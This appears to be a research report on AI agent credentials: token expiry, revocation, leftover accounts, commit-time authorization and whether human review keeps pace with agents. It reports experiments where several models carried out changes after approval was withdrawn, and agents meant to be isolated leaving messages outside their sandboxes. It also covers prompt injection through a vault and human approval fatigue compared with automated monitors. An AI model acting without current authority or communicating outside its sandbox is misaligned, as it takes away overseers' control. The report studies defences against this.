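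### How a token expires and renews

Suppose the address-correcting agent reaches the customer database through OAuth. The firm's authorisation server, which issues its tokens, gives the agent an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token with each request, and the database checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired. In the sample exchange in Microsoft's *4.4 Access Token Response*, the access token lasts one hour. When it expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorisation server and receives a new access token.

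A refresh token usually lasts much longer than the access token it renews. *Access Token Lifetime*, part of an online guide for developers, describes services whose access tokens last from several hours to a couple of weeks and whose refresh tokens never expire. *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a proposed addition to OAuth, points out that the original standard sets no rule on when refresh tokens should expire. An agent that works around the clock with one-hour tokens renews its access about 8,760 times a year, and no person has to approve any of those renewals.

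If a thief copies the access token at 10:40 and it expires at 11:00, the thief can use it for 20 minutes. But a thief who copies the refresh token may be able to keep getting new access tokens until someone cancels the refresh token, and the one-hour limit then gives little protection.

### Expiry, rotation and revocation

Expiry ends a credential at a time fixed in advance. Rotation replaces a secret, such as a password or key, with a new one. Revocation cancels a credential before its end date.

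| Action | Who has to act | When the old credential stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | nobody | at the time fixed in advance |
| Rotation | the secret's manager, or a scheduled program | when the service stops accepting the old secret |
| Revocation, where the service looks up each token | whoever discovers the problem | at the next request |
| Revocation, where the service checks only the token itself | whoever discovers the problem | when the token expires |

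The last row applies to self-contained tokens, which carry all the information a service needs along with the issuer's digital signature. A service can check one quickly because it doesn't have to contact any other system, but the check doesn't show whether an administrator has since withdrawn the access. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, explains that such a token keeps working until it expires, even after an administrator disables the account or removes the role. According to *Revoking Access*, from the same developers' guide, a firm can then only block renewals and wait for the token to expire, unless it can send its services a list of cancelled tokens.

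Looking up every token shortens the delay before a cancellation takes effect, but may not remove it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way to ask a server to cancel a token. According to the draft text edited by Lodderstedt, some servers may learn of the cancellation later than others.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers making every token last about five minutes. A revocation would then take effect within that time, even at services that don't check whether a token has been revoked, but each agent would have to renew 12 times an hour, which slows its work. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because a fast agent can do a lot before even a short time limit runs out. For example, a token could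 allow only five address changes, however quickly the agent makes them. This limit works less well for reading data, since one operation might return the whole customer list.

Revocation is also harder when agents pass work on. An agent may already have used a credential to get another token or authorise a scheduled job before someone cancels it, and *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that cancelling the original credential doesn't necessarily stop either. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that cancels all of a user's existing tokens. That would help when an employee leaves, but it can't stop a job that no longer checks any token.

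Somebody also has to decide to revoke access. Surapani and colleagues list events that should trigger revocation for an agent, including the end of its task, the removal of a tool and a change to its model or instructions. A firm could automate many of these triggers.

### What a renewal checks

How much expiring credentials limit accumulation depends on what the server checks at renewal. At a minimum, it checks that the refresh token is genuine. It can also check whether the account is still active and still holds the permission, in which case shorter tokens make the removal of access take effect sooner. If an administrator removes the agent's right to change customer records at noon, a one-hour token carries the old right until one o'clock at the latest, while a two-week token could carry it for another two weeks. Someone still has to decide to remove the access.

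To reduce unneeded access, the server must also check whether the work continues. For instance, the address-correcting agent's renewal could depend on an open job in the firm's task list, so that the next renewal would fail once a clerk closed the job. Without such a check, the earlier formula for renewal gives the agent permanent access. Watson's draft separates the expiry of a refresh token from the expiry of the user's authorisation, which would let a firm set an end date for the permission itself.

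### The move to 47-day web certificates

Web certificates are the largest test of short lifetimes so far. Their rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of certificate issuers and companies whose software relies on certificates, including the main browser makers. In April 2025, 25 issuers and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted for the Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Five issuers abstained and nobody voted against. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the date of each reduction in certificate lifetime.

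| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The group chose shorter lifetimes partly because revocation works poorly on the web. Its rules require issuers to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, but according to the ballot text, issuers don't consistently do so. Even when an issuer revokes a certificate, browsers have to contact another system to find out, and those checks can be slow or fail. The ballot text calls expiry dates "incredibly reliable" by comparison, since a browser can enforce them on its own.

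Shorter lifetimes also mean more renewals. Moving from 398 days to 47 requires about 8.5 times as many, and if a site's owner misses one, visitors see a security warning or the site stops working. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, published by the issuer DigiCert, calls automation essential. Akamai, which sells internet services, predicts outages at firms that track certificates with spreadsheets and calendars. Both companies have something to sell, but UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate*, guidance for the university's own staff, also recommends automated renewal to avoid human error and expired certificates.

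Automatic renewal prevents outages from expired certificates, but it also removes a chance for someone to ask whether the website is still needed. When administrators renewed certificates by hand, they had to look at each one once a year, and a forgotten site's certificate lapsed. Automation can keep renewing the 47-day certificate of a site for a product the firm stopped selling in 2027.

The new rules require issuers to check more often whether the applicant controls the site's address. By 2029 an issuer may rely on an earlier check for only 10 days, down from 398. In the worst case under the old limits, someone who passed the check just before losing an address could get a new certificate 398 days later and use it for another 398, a total of 796 days. Under the 2029 limits the worst case is 57 days. Software can repeat this check because it can test control of an address. Testing whether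 a firm still needs the website is much harder, and the rules don't require it.

### How often firms replace machine credentials

Many programs still use passwords and keys with no effective end date, so someone has to rotate them. The training organisation SANS Institute surveyed security professionals, and its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations fail to rotate most of their non-human credentials every 90 days.

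That headline is hard to reconcile with the survey's other answers. Only 8% of organisations rotate more than three quarters of these credentials every 90 days, and the 92% appears to be all the others, which would include organisations that rotate a majority, such as 60%. The more useful figure, from Greene (2026) in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, is that 59% rotate fewer than half. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* adds that 15% don't know their rate.

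| Share of non-human credentials replaced every 90 days | Organisations |
|---|---|
| More than 75% | 8% |
| Between half and 75% (by subtraction) | about 18% |
| Fewer than half | 59% |
| Don't know | 15% |

More than 500 people took part in the survey, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, and about 85% of them worked in the United States. Greene writes that sponsors had no role in the survey's design or analysis, which makes it more independent than the CyberArk and Delinea surveys, but the answers are still people's own estimates.

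People usually leave a key alone because they fear breaking whatever depends on it, and that fear is reasonable. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare had a 67-minute outage, during which customers couldn't save data, after it rotated credentials and put the new ones in a development environment instead of the live one.

Even perfect rotation would leave the number of excess permissions unchanged, because each new key grants the same access as the old one. But rotation does give a firm a chance to remove some, since whoever replaces a key has to find the programs that use it. If there are none, the firm can delete the key and the permissions behind it.

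### How long leaked secrets keep working

Developers sometimes publish code that contains a working password or key. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding these secrets, scans public code on GitHub and later tests whether the secrets it found still work. Nearly 70% of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that just over 64% still worked a year later.

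| Year of leak | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If owners respond to each year's leaks in the same way, they cancel about a quarter of the leaked secrets fairly soon and very few of the rest later. At the rate they cancelled secrets between the two tests, they would take nearly eight more years to cancel half of the 2022 secrets that still work. Excess entitlements follow a similar pattern if reviewers miss the same ones every time.

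GitGuardian benefits from alarming figures, and its report doesn't give the size of the retested group. The percentages also cover only secrets that software could confirm as valid, and GitGuardian rates about 10% of valid secrets as low-impact. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study of a different setting, also found slow correction. Working credentials exposed on websites stayed publicly visible for 12 months on average, with only a 10% drop in the first month. The study measured how long outsiders could see a credential, which may differ from how long it worked.

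GitGuardian's work with Google on leaked certificate keys gives a useful comparison, because certificates, unlike many other secrets, expire. The researchers collected a million leaked private keys and matched about 45,000 of them to trusted certificates. Roughly half of the matched keys appear to have had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025, only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid.

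Expiry probably explains most of that fall. The researchers emailed 600 affected organisations and fewer than 10% replied, so it is unlikely that most owners had noticed the leaks and acted. The comparison is rough because the keys leaked at different times and issuers may have revoked some certificates early. Still, it is good evidence that short lifetimes make stolen credentials useless even when their owners do nothing.

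### Four credentials that Cloudflare missed

In October 2023 intruders broke into Okta, a company that supplies login systems, and obtained credentials belonging to its customer Cloudflare. Cloudflare set out to replace them all. Its own account, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas), reports that staff missed one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands of credentials, because they mistakenly believed these four were unused.

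Intruders began trying the four credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the date Cloudflare gives for the Okta break-in. They reached Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug database and some of its source code before staff detected them on 23 November and shut them out the next day. They also created a new user account to keep their access in case Cloudflare disabled the one they were using, and staff had to find and close the new account separately. Cloudflare found no effect on customer data or systems. Its technical staff then spent more than a month on the response, which included replacing over 5,000 production credentials.

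Cloudflare believed the four credentials were unused, which should have been a reason to delete them, since removing a credential that no program needs breaks nothing. The belief was wrong, so deleting them would have broken something and revealed the mistake. Cloudflare left them alone, and the risk remained.

Routine rotation every 90 days probably wouldn't have helped. If the theft fell at a random point in the cycle, each credential had about a 30% chance of being replaced within the 27 days. Credentials lasting one day would have expired long before the intruders tried them, unless the intruders had also taken the means to renew them. Expiry also has the advantage of not depending on a complete list.

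### Keeping the secret away from the agent

An agent that holds a key can leak it into its conversation history, its logs or the code it writes. If nobody cancels the key, somebody has to find every copy. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes vaults that store credentials apart from the agent's code, but notes that developers still handle agents' secrets in improvised ways.

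With a vault, the address-correcting agent would name the connection to use, such as "customer database", and the change to make. A trusted component outside the agent's environment would add the key, send the request to the address set for that connection, and return the answer, so the agent would never see the key.

On 27 September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a vault built by their employer, Corvic AI (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026). They ran code where an agent's code would run and searched for the vault's key in the environment's settings, in common storage places and in the code's own requests. They also sent requests to outside services that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach the key to a request for the wrong address. The vault did not do so, and the same code could still use GitHub through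 it. All 16 checks had the expected security result.

A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. Nothing leaked, but keeping a key safe doesn't guarantee that the connection works.

Sixteen checks by a company on its own product provide only modest evidence. Kenney and colleagues say they did not test what happens when a site redirects a request elsewhere or when an attacker controls the approved destination. They also did not verify how the vault stores keys, how completely it deletes them or how quickly it rotates them. An independent attempt to break the vault would provide much stronger evidence.

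Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The rating for reuse of a stolen long-lived token fell from 20 to 8, but the one for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The reasoning behind the small drop is sound, though, because a vault doesn't change what the service at the other end allows. If the key can delete customer records, hidden instructions in an email might still lead the agent to delete them through the vault.

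A vault does make clean-up easier. A firm can rotate a key in one place without searching for copies in old conversations, and it can cut off an agent by removing the connection. But keys stored together are a more valuable target for attackers. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised affected users to replace them. Connections can also accumulate as permissions do, even if the agent never holds a key.

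## What remains after a permission ends or a sandbox is deleted?

Even when a permission expires on time, the changes an agent made with it can remain. An agent with one hour of access can send a message, publish code or create an account, and none of these disappears when the hour ends. Deleting the agent's sandbox doesn't remove them either, because they exist on other systems.

### What deleting a sandbox erases

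Deleting a disposable sandbox stops any programs the agent left running and erases its saved files, its local memory and any keys stored inside. This clean-up is very reliable because nobody has to judge which items the agent still needs. A malicious program that the agent installed during one task can't interfere with the next. In the earlier model, the removal share is 1 and the clean-up happens after every task, but this applies only to what is inside the sandbox.

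| What the agent leaves | After the operator deletes the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Downloaded files and running programs | gone |
| A key stored in the sandbox | that copy is gone, but any other copy still works |
| A message to a customer | still in the customer's inbox |
| Code published on a public site | still there for anyone to copy |
| An account or key created on another system | still works |
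| A job scheduled on another system | runs at its next set time |
| Data copied to another system | still there |
| Notes in memory shared with other agents | still readable |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes between lasting memory, lasting changes to the environment and lasting authority to act. It argues that lasting permissions pose a different kind of risk from lasting memory. The harm from a misleading email depends on how its readers respond, whereas anyone with the key to a leftover account can keep using it to take new actions.

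Notes left in an agent's memory can also affect its later work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, warns that malicious text stored during one ordinary session can influence the agent much later, after the attacker has gone. Deleting the original note may not help if the agent has already copied its contents into a summary.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, left more than 70,000 messages and files in a shared location outside their environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these exchanges often began when one agent left a note or file, usually as memory, and others found it.

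### A one-hour grant that leaves a working account

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to set up a nightly export of a firm's orders. The agent needs to create an account for the export, so it gets permission to manage accounts on the orders database for one hour.

| Time | Event | Agent's right to manage accounts | Export account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | the system grants the right | active | doesn't exist |
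| 14:20 | the agent creates the account and puts its key in the firm's job scheduler | active | works |
| 15:00 | the grant expires | ended | works |
| 15:05 | the operator deletes the sandbox | ended | works |
| 02:00 | the scheduler runs the first export | ended | works |

The agent's permission ended at three o'clock, but the export account has no expiry time. If the account lasts a year, a one-hour grant will have led to almost 8,760 hours of access to the orders.

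The account has a purpose while people use the export. Once they stop, it is excess, and reviewers may miss it because it doesn't belong to an employee.

A count of active grants doesn't include the accounts that remain after grants end. Suppose a firm makes 100 one-hour grants a month, and five of them each leave behind an account that nobody needs. On average, about 0.14 grants are active at any moment. If each unneeded account lasts five years, the firm will eventually have about 300 of them.

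Ending the original grant is still worthwhile. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a system that gives a coding agent access to an extra file for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished. A comparison system granted the same access at the same points but never withdrew it. Agents completed the same tasks under both systems. When they tried to use the access after it was no longer needed, the first system refused all 10 attempts and the comparison system allowed all 10.

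### Actions that go beyond their approval

The engineer approved the export account, and the agent created it while its permission was valid. Lasting changes can also come from actions that nobody approved, or that someone approved under conditions that have since changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a preprint from July revised in November, collects 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) about such failures. Thirteen concern the agent product OpenClaw, two Cursor and two Claude Code, and the vendors had fixed all 17 flaws.

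In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the user gave that approval. One product ran a command on a different machine from the one the user had approved. Another showed the user a command but hid some of its instructions. In a third case, a user permanently approved one exact command, and the product then accepted the same program with different instructions.

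In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it. In another, an administrator tightened the rules while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and the product still carried it out.

These advisories show that the failures occur in real products, but not how often. Santos-Grueiro included only flaws that met a definition set in advance and left out four ambiguous ones, so the split between 12 and five isn't a measured rate. The permanent approval is especially relevant to accumulation because it gave the agent a broader entitlement than the user intended, and a reviewer reading the approved command would have had no reason to suspect that.

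### What agents did when an owner withdrew approval

Santos-Grueiro also tested how five language models respond when their authority changes during a task. Each of 18 tasks required a lasting change to a service, and the instructions allowed that change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent began, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. Each task had two such changes, so every model had 36 runs in each version of the test.

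In one version, the agent received no signal. In another, it received a notice along with the result of its preparations. In the last, it could check the current status with a tool, but had to decide to do so. The table counts runs in which the agent finished the task by making an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
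| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's automatic safeguards refused many of its requests, so its results cover a selected group of tasks.

In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so the high numbers don't necessarily mean that the models ignored their instructions. But the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made unauthorised changes in 8 of those 14 cases and Gemma in 13.

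A notice worked very well for the three strongest models but less well for Qwen, mostly because Qwen often sent the final change together with its preparations, before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when a model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet checked in only 12.

Measuring an agent by the tasks it completes can hide these failures. Santos-Grueiro added revocable approvals to three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public test for agents. When the owner withdrew approval just before the first change, every model except Qwen still made the change in all three tasks. The official scoring program gave them full marks because it compares only the contents of the database.

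### Checking approval when the change happens

An owner can withdraw approval after an agent's last check, so even a careful agent can act without authority. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service itself checks the approval when it makes the change.

Suppose an agent has repaired a program and wants to make the new version live. The agent reads the owner's approval and prepares the release. The owner then withdraws the approval because of a newly discovered problem, but the agent doesn't know this and asks to publish. An ordinary check tests only whether the live program has changed since the agent prepared its version. It hasn't, so the release goes ahead.

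Under commit-time authorization, the publishing service would also require that:

- the approval is still in force
- the facts it depended on still hold
- any required earlier steps are complete
- the approval covers this exact release
- nobody has cancelled the work that produced the request

A single approval must satisfy every condition. The agent can't combine an old approval for version 7 with newer evidence that version 8 is current, because nobody approved the release of version 8.

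The service must also check approval and publish in one indivisible step. Otherwise the owner could withdraw approval between the two, and the service would still publish. In another experiment, approvals and support tickets were on separate services, and two defences looked up the approval again before changing a ticket. When the owner withdrew approval after that lookup, both defences let the change through in all 15 runs each.

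Santos-Grueiro tested the deployment case by having agents repair two old bugs and publish the repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each did both tasks twice, for 12 runs per condition. When the owner silently withdrew approval and the service made only the ordinary check, all 12 unauthorised releases went live. With the protected check, no unauthorised releases went live, and all 12 releases with valid approval still went through.

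After a refusal, the agents published to a separately approved test site in 11 of the 12 runs, as instructed, and stopped in the remaining run. Every unauthorised release passed its software tests, so testing the code would not have revealed the missing approval. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished the tasks even with valid approval, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

With the check in place, no unauthorised releases went through, which is unsurprising because the service refuses exactly what the experiment defines as unauthorised. It is more informative that capable agents attempted the withdrawn releases and that the check did not block legitimate ones.

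The check was also fast, adding an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the step that admits a request and less than 1 millisecond to a whole process lasting about 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures are relative to a simpler system that enforced the same approvals, so the delay would be longer relative to a system with no approval check. In busy systems, failed changes can be a bigger problem than the delay. When 16 workers tried to change the same item at once, only one could succeed, because its change made the version named in the other approvals out of date.

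When approvals and data are on different services, the proposed design uses a short-lived pass that allows one exact change. Withdrawing an approval doesn't cancel a pass already issued, so the change can still go through until the pass expires.

The safety proof assumes that every change goes through the protected service, that the firm's policy lists every relevant condition and that the services issuing approvals are honest. It doesn't cover an agent's intentions, recovering from crashes or reversing changes across several services. Santos-Grueiro wrote the approval policies used in the deployment test and did not test failures of the approval service or attempts to overwhelm it.

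Commit-time authorization also wouldn't have prevented the leftover export account. The agent created it at 14:20 under a valid approval, so the service would have allowed it.

### Recording what each grant created

To clean up after the export agent, the firm has to know that the agent used the two o'clock grant to create the account. It could record what the agent created with each grant, which system holds each item and who requested the work. The service that creates the account should write this record, because an agent might omit something or lose the record when the operator deletes its sandbox.

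*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a procedure for closing everything that depends on a withdrawn grant. The firm first stops anyone from issuing new permissions under the grant. Each service then blocks further changes that rely on it and accounts for any credentials, queued tasks and scheduled jobs that still depend on it. The procedure ends with a finding that everything is closed, that something is still active, or that the evidence is incomplete.

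Some items may be worth keeping. Suppose two projects share a program that processes orders, and one project ends. Deleting the program would harm the remaining project, but leaving it alone might let it keep using the ended project's authority. The procedure keeps the program only if the remaining project's permission is sufficient on its own, and formally transfers the program to that permission.

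In the paper's tests, cancelling a task did not stop an already scheduled change in either run. Stopping new permissions did not stop it either, unless the change was also blocked at the receiving service. With that block in place, the service rejected the change in all four runs. These were small tests in software built for the purpose, and real services may not offer the same controls. If an outside service can't list its pending work, block it or confirm that it has ended, the firm can't prove that the grant no longer has any effect.

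A record of leftovers can also help reverse completed actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that requires a list of the agent's completed actions and, where possible, an action to counter each one. For the export account, the entry could name the command that disables the account and the scheduled job that uses its key.

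### Owners and end dates for what agents create

Even a complete record is useful only if someone acts on it. A firm could require every account, key and scheduled job that an agent creates to have a human owner and an end date. The owner should be the person or team that asked for the work, because the agent may no longer exist when a question arises.

In the earlier example, five grants a month each leave behind an unneeded account. If those accounts expire after a month, about five exist at any time instead of 300. If owners renew 95% of them each month without checking, each account lasts 20 months on average and the total rises to about 100.

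A stricter rule would stop an agent from creating anything that outlasts its own grant unless someone separately approves it. The engineer knows from the start that a nightly export needs a lasting account, so approving one that can read orders until 31 December would take little extra effort. An account created only to test a connection would expire with the agent's one-hour grant.

End dates will sometimes break things that people still need. Disabling an account first and deleting it two weeks later makes these problems easier to fix. If a nightly export stops, someone will probably notice the next morning, and an administrator can quickly restore the account. The two-week delay would not protect a job that runs once a year, so the owner needs to record how often people use the account.

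An end date works only if a system the firm controls can enforce it. The orders database can disable an account on 31 December, but it can't erase a spreadsheet that a supplier downloaded in June.

### Undoing what an agent did

Ending leftover access doesn't reverse what an agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working memory from the changes it makes in the outside world. An operator can return the memory to an earlier point by deleting the later text. Some outside changes can also be reversed exactly. For others, a firm can only provide an acceptable substitute, such as a refund, and for some it can do neither.

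*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring exactly what was there before. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever reverses the change must already have the right to do so without another person's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Under the second condition, an expiring permission can make clean-up harder, because after three o'clock the export agent no longer has the right to delete the account it created. The firm could make the agent remove anything temporary before its grant ends, or give a separate program the right to delete only items on the record.

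Restoring an old state can also destroy newer work. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit in all four, but it left the decision to a person when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created restored the original state but also deleted information someone had added since. These were small tests on invented data, but the same problem would arise if a colleague had built a report that relied on the export account.

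The two researchers also classified 536 tools that agents can use to reach other software. In draft labels made with AI assistance, they judged that 203 of the tools change something and that 115 of those, more than half, make changes nobody can reverse. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the 536 labels, also with AI suggestions. He agreed with 75, and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than their draft labels indicated and 6 as easier. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the review gives no reason to think the estimate is much too high.

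| Effect | What the firm can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited private file | restore an earlier copy | loss of later edits |
| Unneeded account | disable or delete it | data its users copied |
| Scheduled job | cancel it | results of earlier runs |
| Mistaken payment | request a refund | costs, or no refund |
| Published key | cancel and replace it | anything a thief did before then |
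| Published customer data | take down the page | copies, and what readers now know |
| Deleted data with no backup | recreate what it can | the loss of everything else |

Disclosure is the clearest example of an effect that nobody can undo. People who read a message on a website still know what it said after it is deleted. A firm can make a leaked key useless by replacing it, but it can't replace a customer's medical history or date of birth.

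*Parallax* (2026) therefore puts more weight on checks before an agent acts on outside systems, including human approval for irreversible actions. A firm could also hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes so that someone could cancel a mistake before anyone reads it. The delay would help only if a person or another program checked the messages during that time.

Asking for approval before every action that might be hard to reverse would create many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing 1,209 harmless tasks. The rule would have required 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per task.

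## Can review at human speed keep up with AI agents?

People can't keep up if they have to judge every permission that agents use. Suppose a firm's agents finish 10,000 tasks a day and make 1.6 approval requests per task, the rate in Waghmare and Sufi's test. At eight seconds a request, answering them would take about 36 hours every day. But if software automatically removes most unneeded access, people may still have time to judge a small number of important cases.

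### How many entitlements a team can review

In the student experiment by Baumer and colleagues, 160 decisions took 22 minutes on average, or about 8 seconds each. For illustration, reviewers who spent a total of 100 hours a month at that pace would make about 43,600 decisions. If they removed 5% of the excess entitlements they saw, the rough estimate for the telecoms company, they would remove about 2,200 a month if every item on their list were excess. If 22.8% of the items were excess, as the experts estimated, they would remove about 500.

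The 8-second figure comes from students, who caught about three quarters of the excess permissions. The removal share comes from managers in the telecoms study, which doesn't report how long they spent on each decision. A manager who has to find out what a permission does will take much longer than 8 seconds, while one who approves everything may take less.

Suppose a firm's agents leave behind 10,000 excess entitlements a month and only reviewers remove them. As the excess builds up, it fills more of the reviewers' list, so they remove more each month. The total stops growing once removals match arrivals:

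share of the list that is excess = new excess per month ÷ (decisions per month × removal share)

If the result is above 100%, removals can never catch up and the total grows without limit.

| Change | Most that reviewers can remove a month | Share of the list that is excess when the total settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | never settles |
| Twice the reviewing hours | 4,400 | never settles |
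| Half as many new excess entitlements | 2,200 | never settles |
| Software removes 90% before reviewers see them | 2,200 | 46% |
| Reviewers catch 75% instead of 5% | 32,700 | 31% |
| Software removes 90% and reviewers catch 75% | 32,700 | 3% |

New excess permissions appear more than four times as fast as reviewers can remove them, so doubling review hours or halving the number of grants isn't enough. Better decisions by reviewers could help most, because the share they remove could in principle rise fifteenfold. But attempts to make reviewers more accurate have mostly made them faster instead. Removing access automatically when a task ends looks easier, since it doesn't require better judgment.

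The firm could also hire more reviewers. If reviewers revoke 5% of the excess entitlements they see, removing 10,000 a month takes at least 200,000 decisions, which is about 460 hours of work, or three full-time jobs. That minimum assumes every entitlement on the list is excess. If only 22.8% are, the work takes about a dozen people. That is expensive but possible, so whether people can keep up depends heavily on how fast excess entitlements arrive.

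### How many identities and agents firms have

The usual evidence for a fast inflow is the ratio of non-human identities to people. SC Media, a security news outlet, credits the research firm Gartner with a ratio of slightly more than 80 to 1, but the number probably comes from CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1*, which announced a 2025 survey of 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey with the same title and polling firm as the 2025 one, puts the ratio at 109 to 1.

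Two other vendors counted identities in data from real systems. Veza found 17 per worker in 2024. Help Net Security's *Secrets are leaking everywhere, and bots are to blame* reports that Entro, which sells tools for managing these identities, found 144 per person in the first half of 2025, up from 92 a year earlier. Entro analysed more than 27 million non-human identities, according to Cabra's *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*.

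| Source | Year | Non-human identities per person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veza | 2024 | 17 | system data |
| CyberArk | 2025 | more than 80 | survey |
| Entro, in Help Net Security | 2025 | 144 | system data |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2026 | 109 | survey |

The highest ratio is more than eight times the lowest, probably more because the companies count different things and have different customers than because of growth. The surveys are also hard to reconcile. Palo Alto Networks' 109 identities per person include 79 AI agents and 30 other identities. If agents made up less than a quarter of the 2025 figure, the number of other identities per person fell by more than half in a year, yet respondents expected machine identities to grow by 77% in the next year. They also expected human identities to grow by 56%, far faster than most firms hire. The surveys are reasonable evidence that non-human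 identities greatly outnumber people, but not of how quickly their number is growing.

Anthropic has published figures showing that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made that month.

Neither the ratios nor the agent counts show how many new entitlements agents receive. Thousands of agents might work in disposable sandboxes and share one narrow account, while a single long-running assistant could collect hundreds of permissions. If 30,000 running agents each left one excess entitlement a week, they would add about 130,000 a month. At a 5% removal rate, removing those would take at least 6,000 hours of reviewing a month, or 37 full-time people. If the agents left nothing outside their sandboxes, reviewers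 would have almost nothing to do. A firm therefore needs to count new entitlements directly, using records from the systems that grant them.

### Approving requests as they arrive

A firm could try to prevent the excess by having a person approve each request before the agent acts. The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the 93% approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

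If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. To measure how careful reviewers are, researchers therefore need to know which requests they should have refused.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The same commands also went through an automated check that uses a language model to review each action. Two of the four counts below were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

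| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated check caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added very little to the check.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many. But testers let about 83% through even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment that wasn't theirs.

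Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify replacing the prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable. Its data from real use also favor the automated check, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

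People examine other kinds of request more closely. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole piece of work. Many of those rejections were probably about the design rather than safety. Still, a plan describes the purpose of the work in terms the user understands, which a single command often doesn't.

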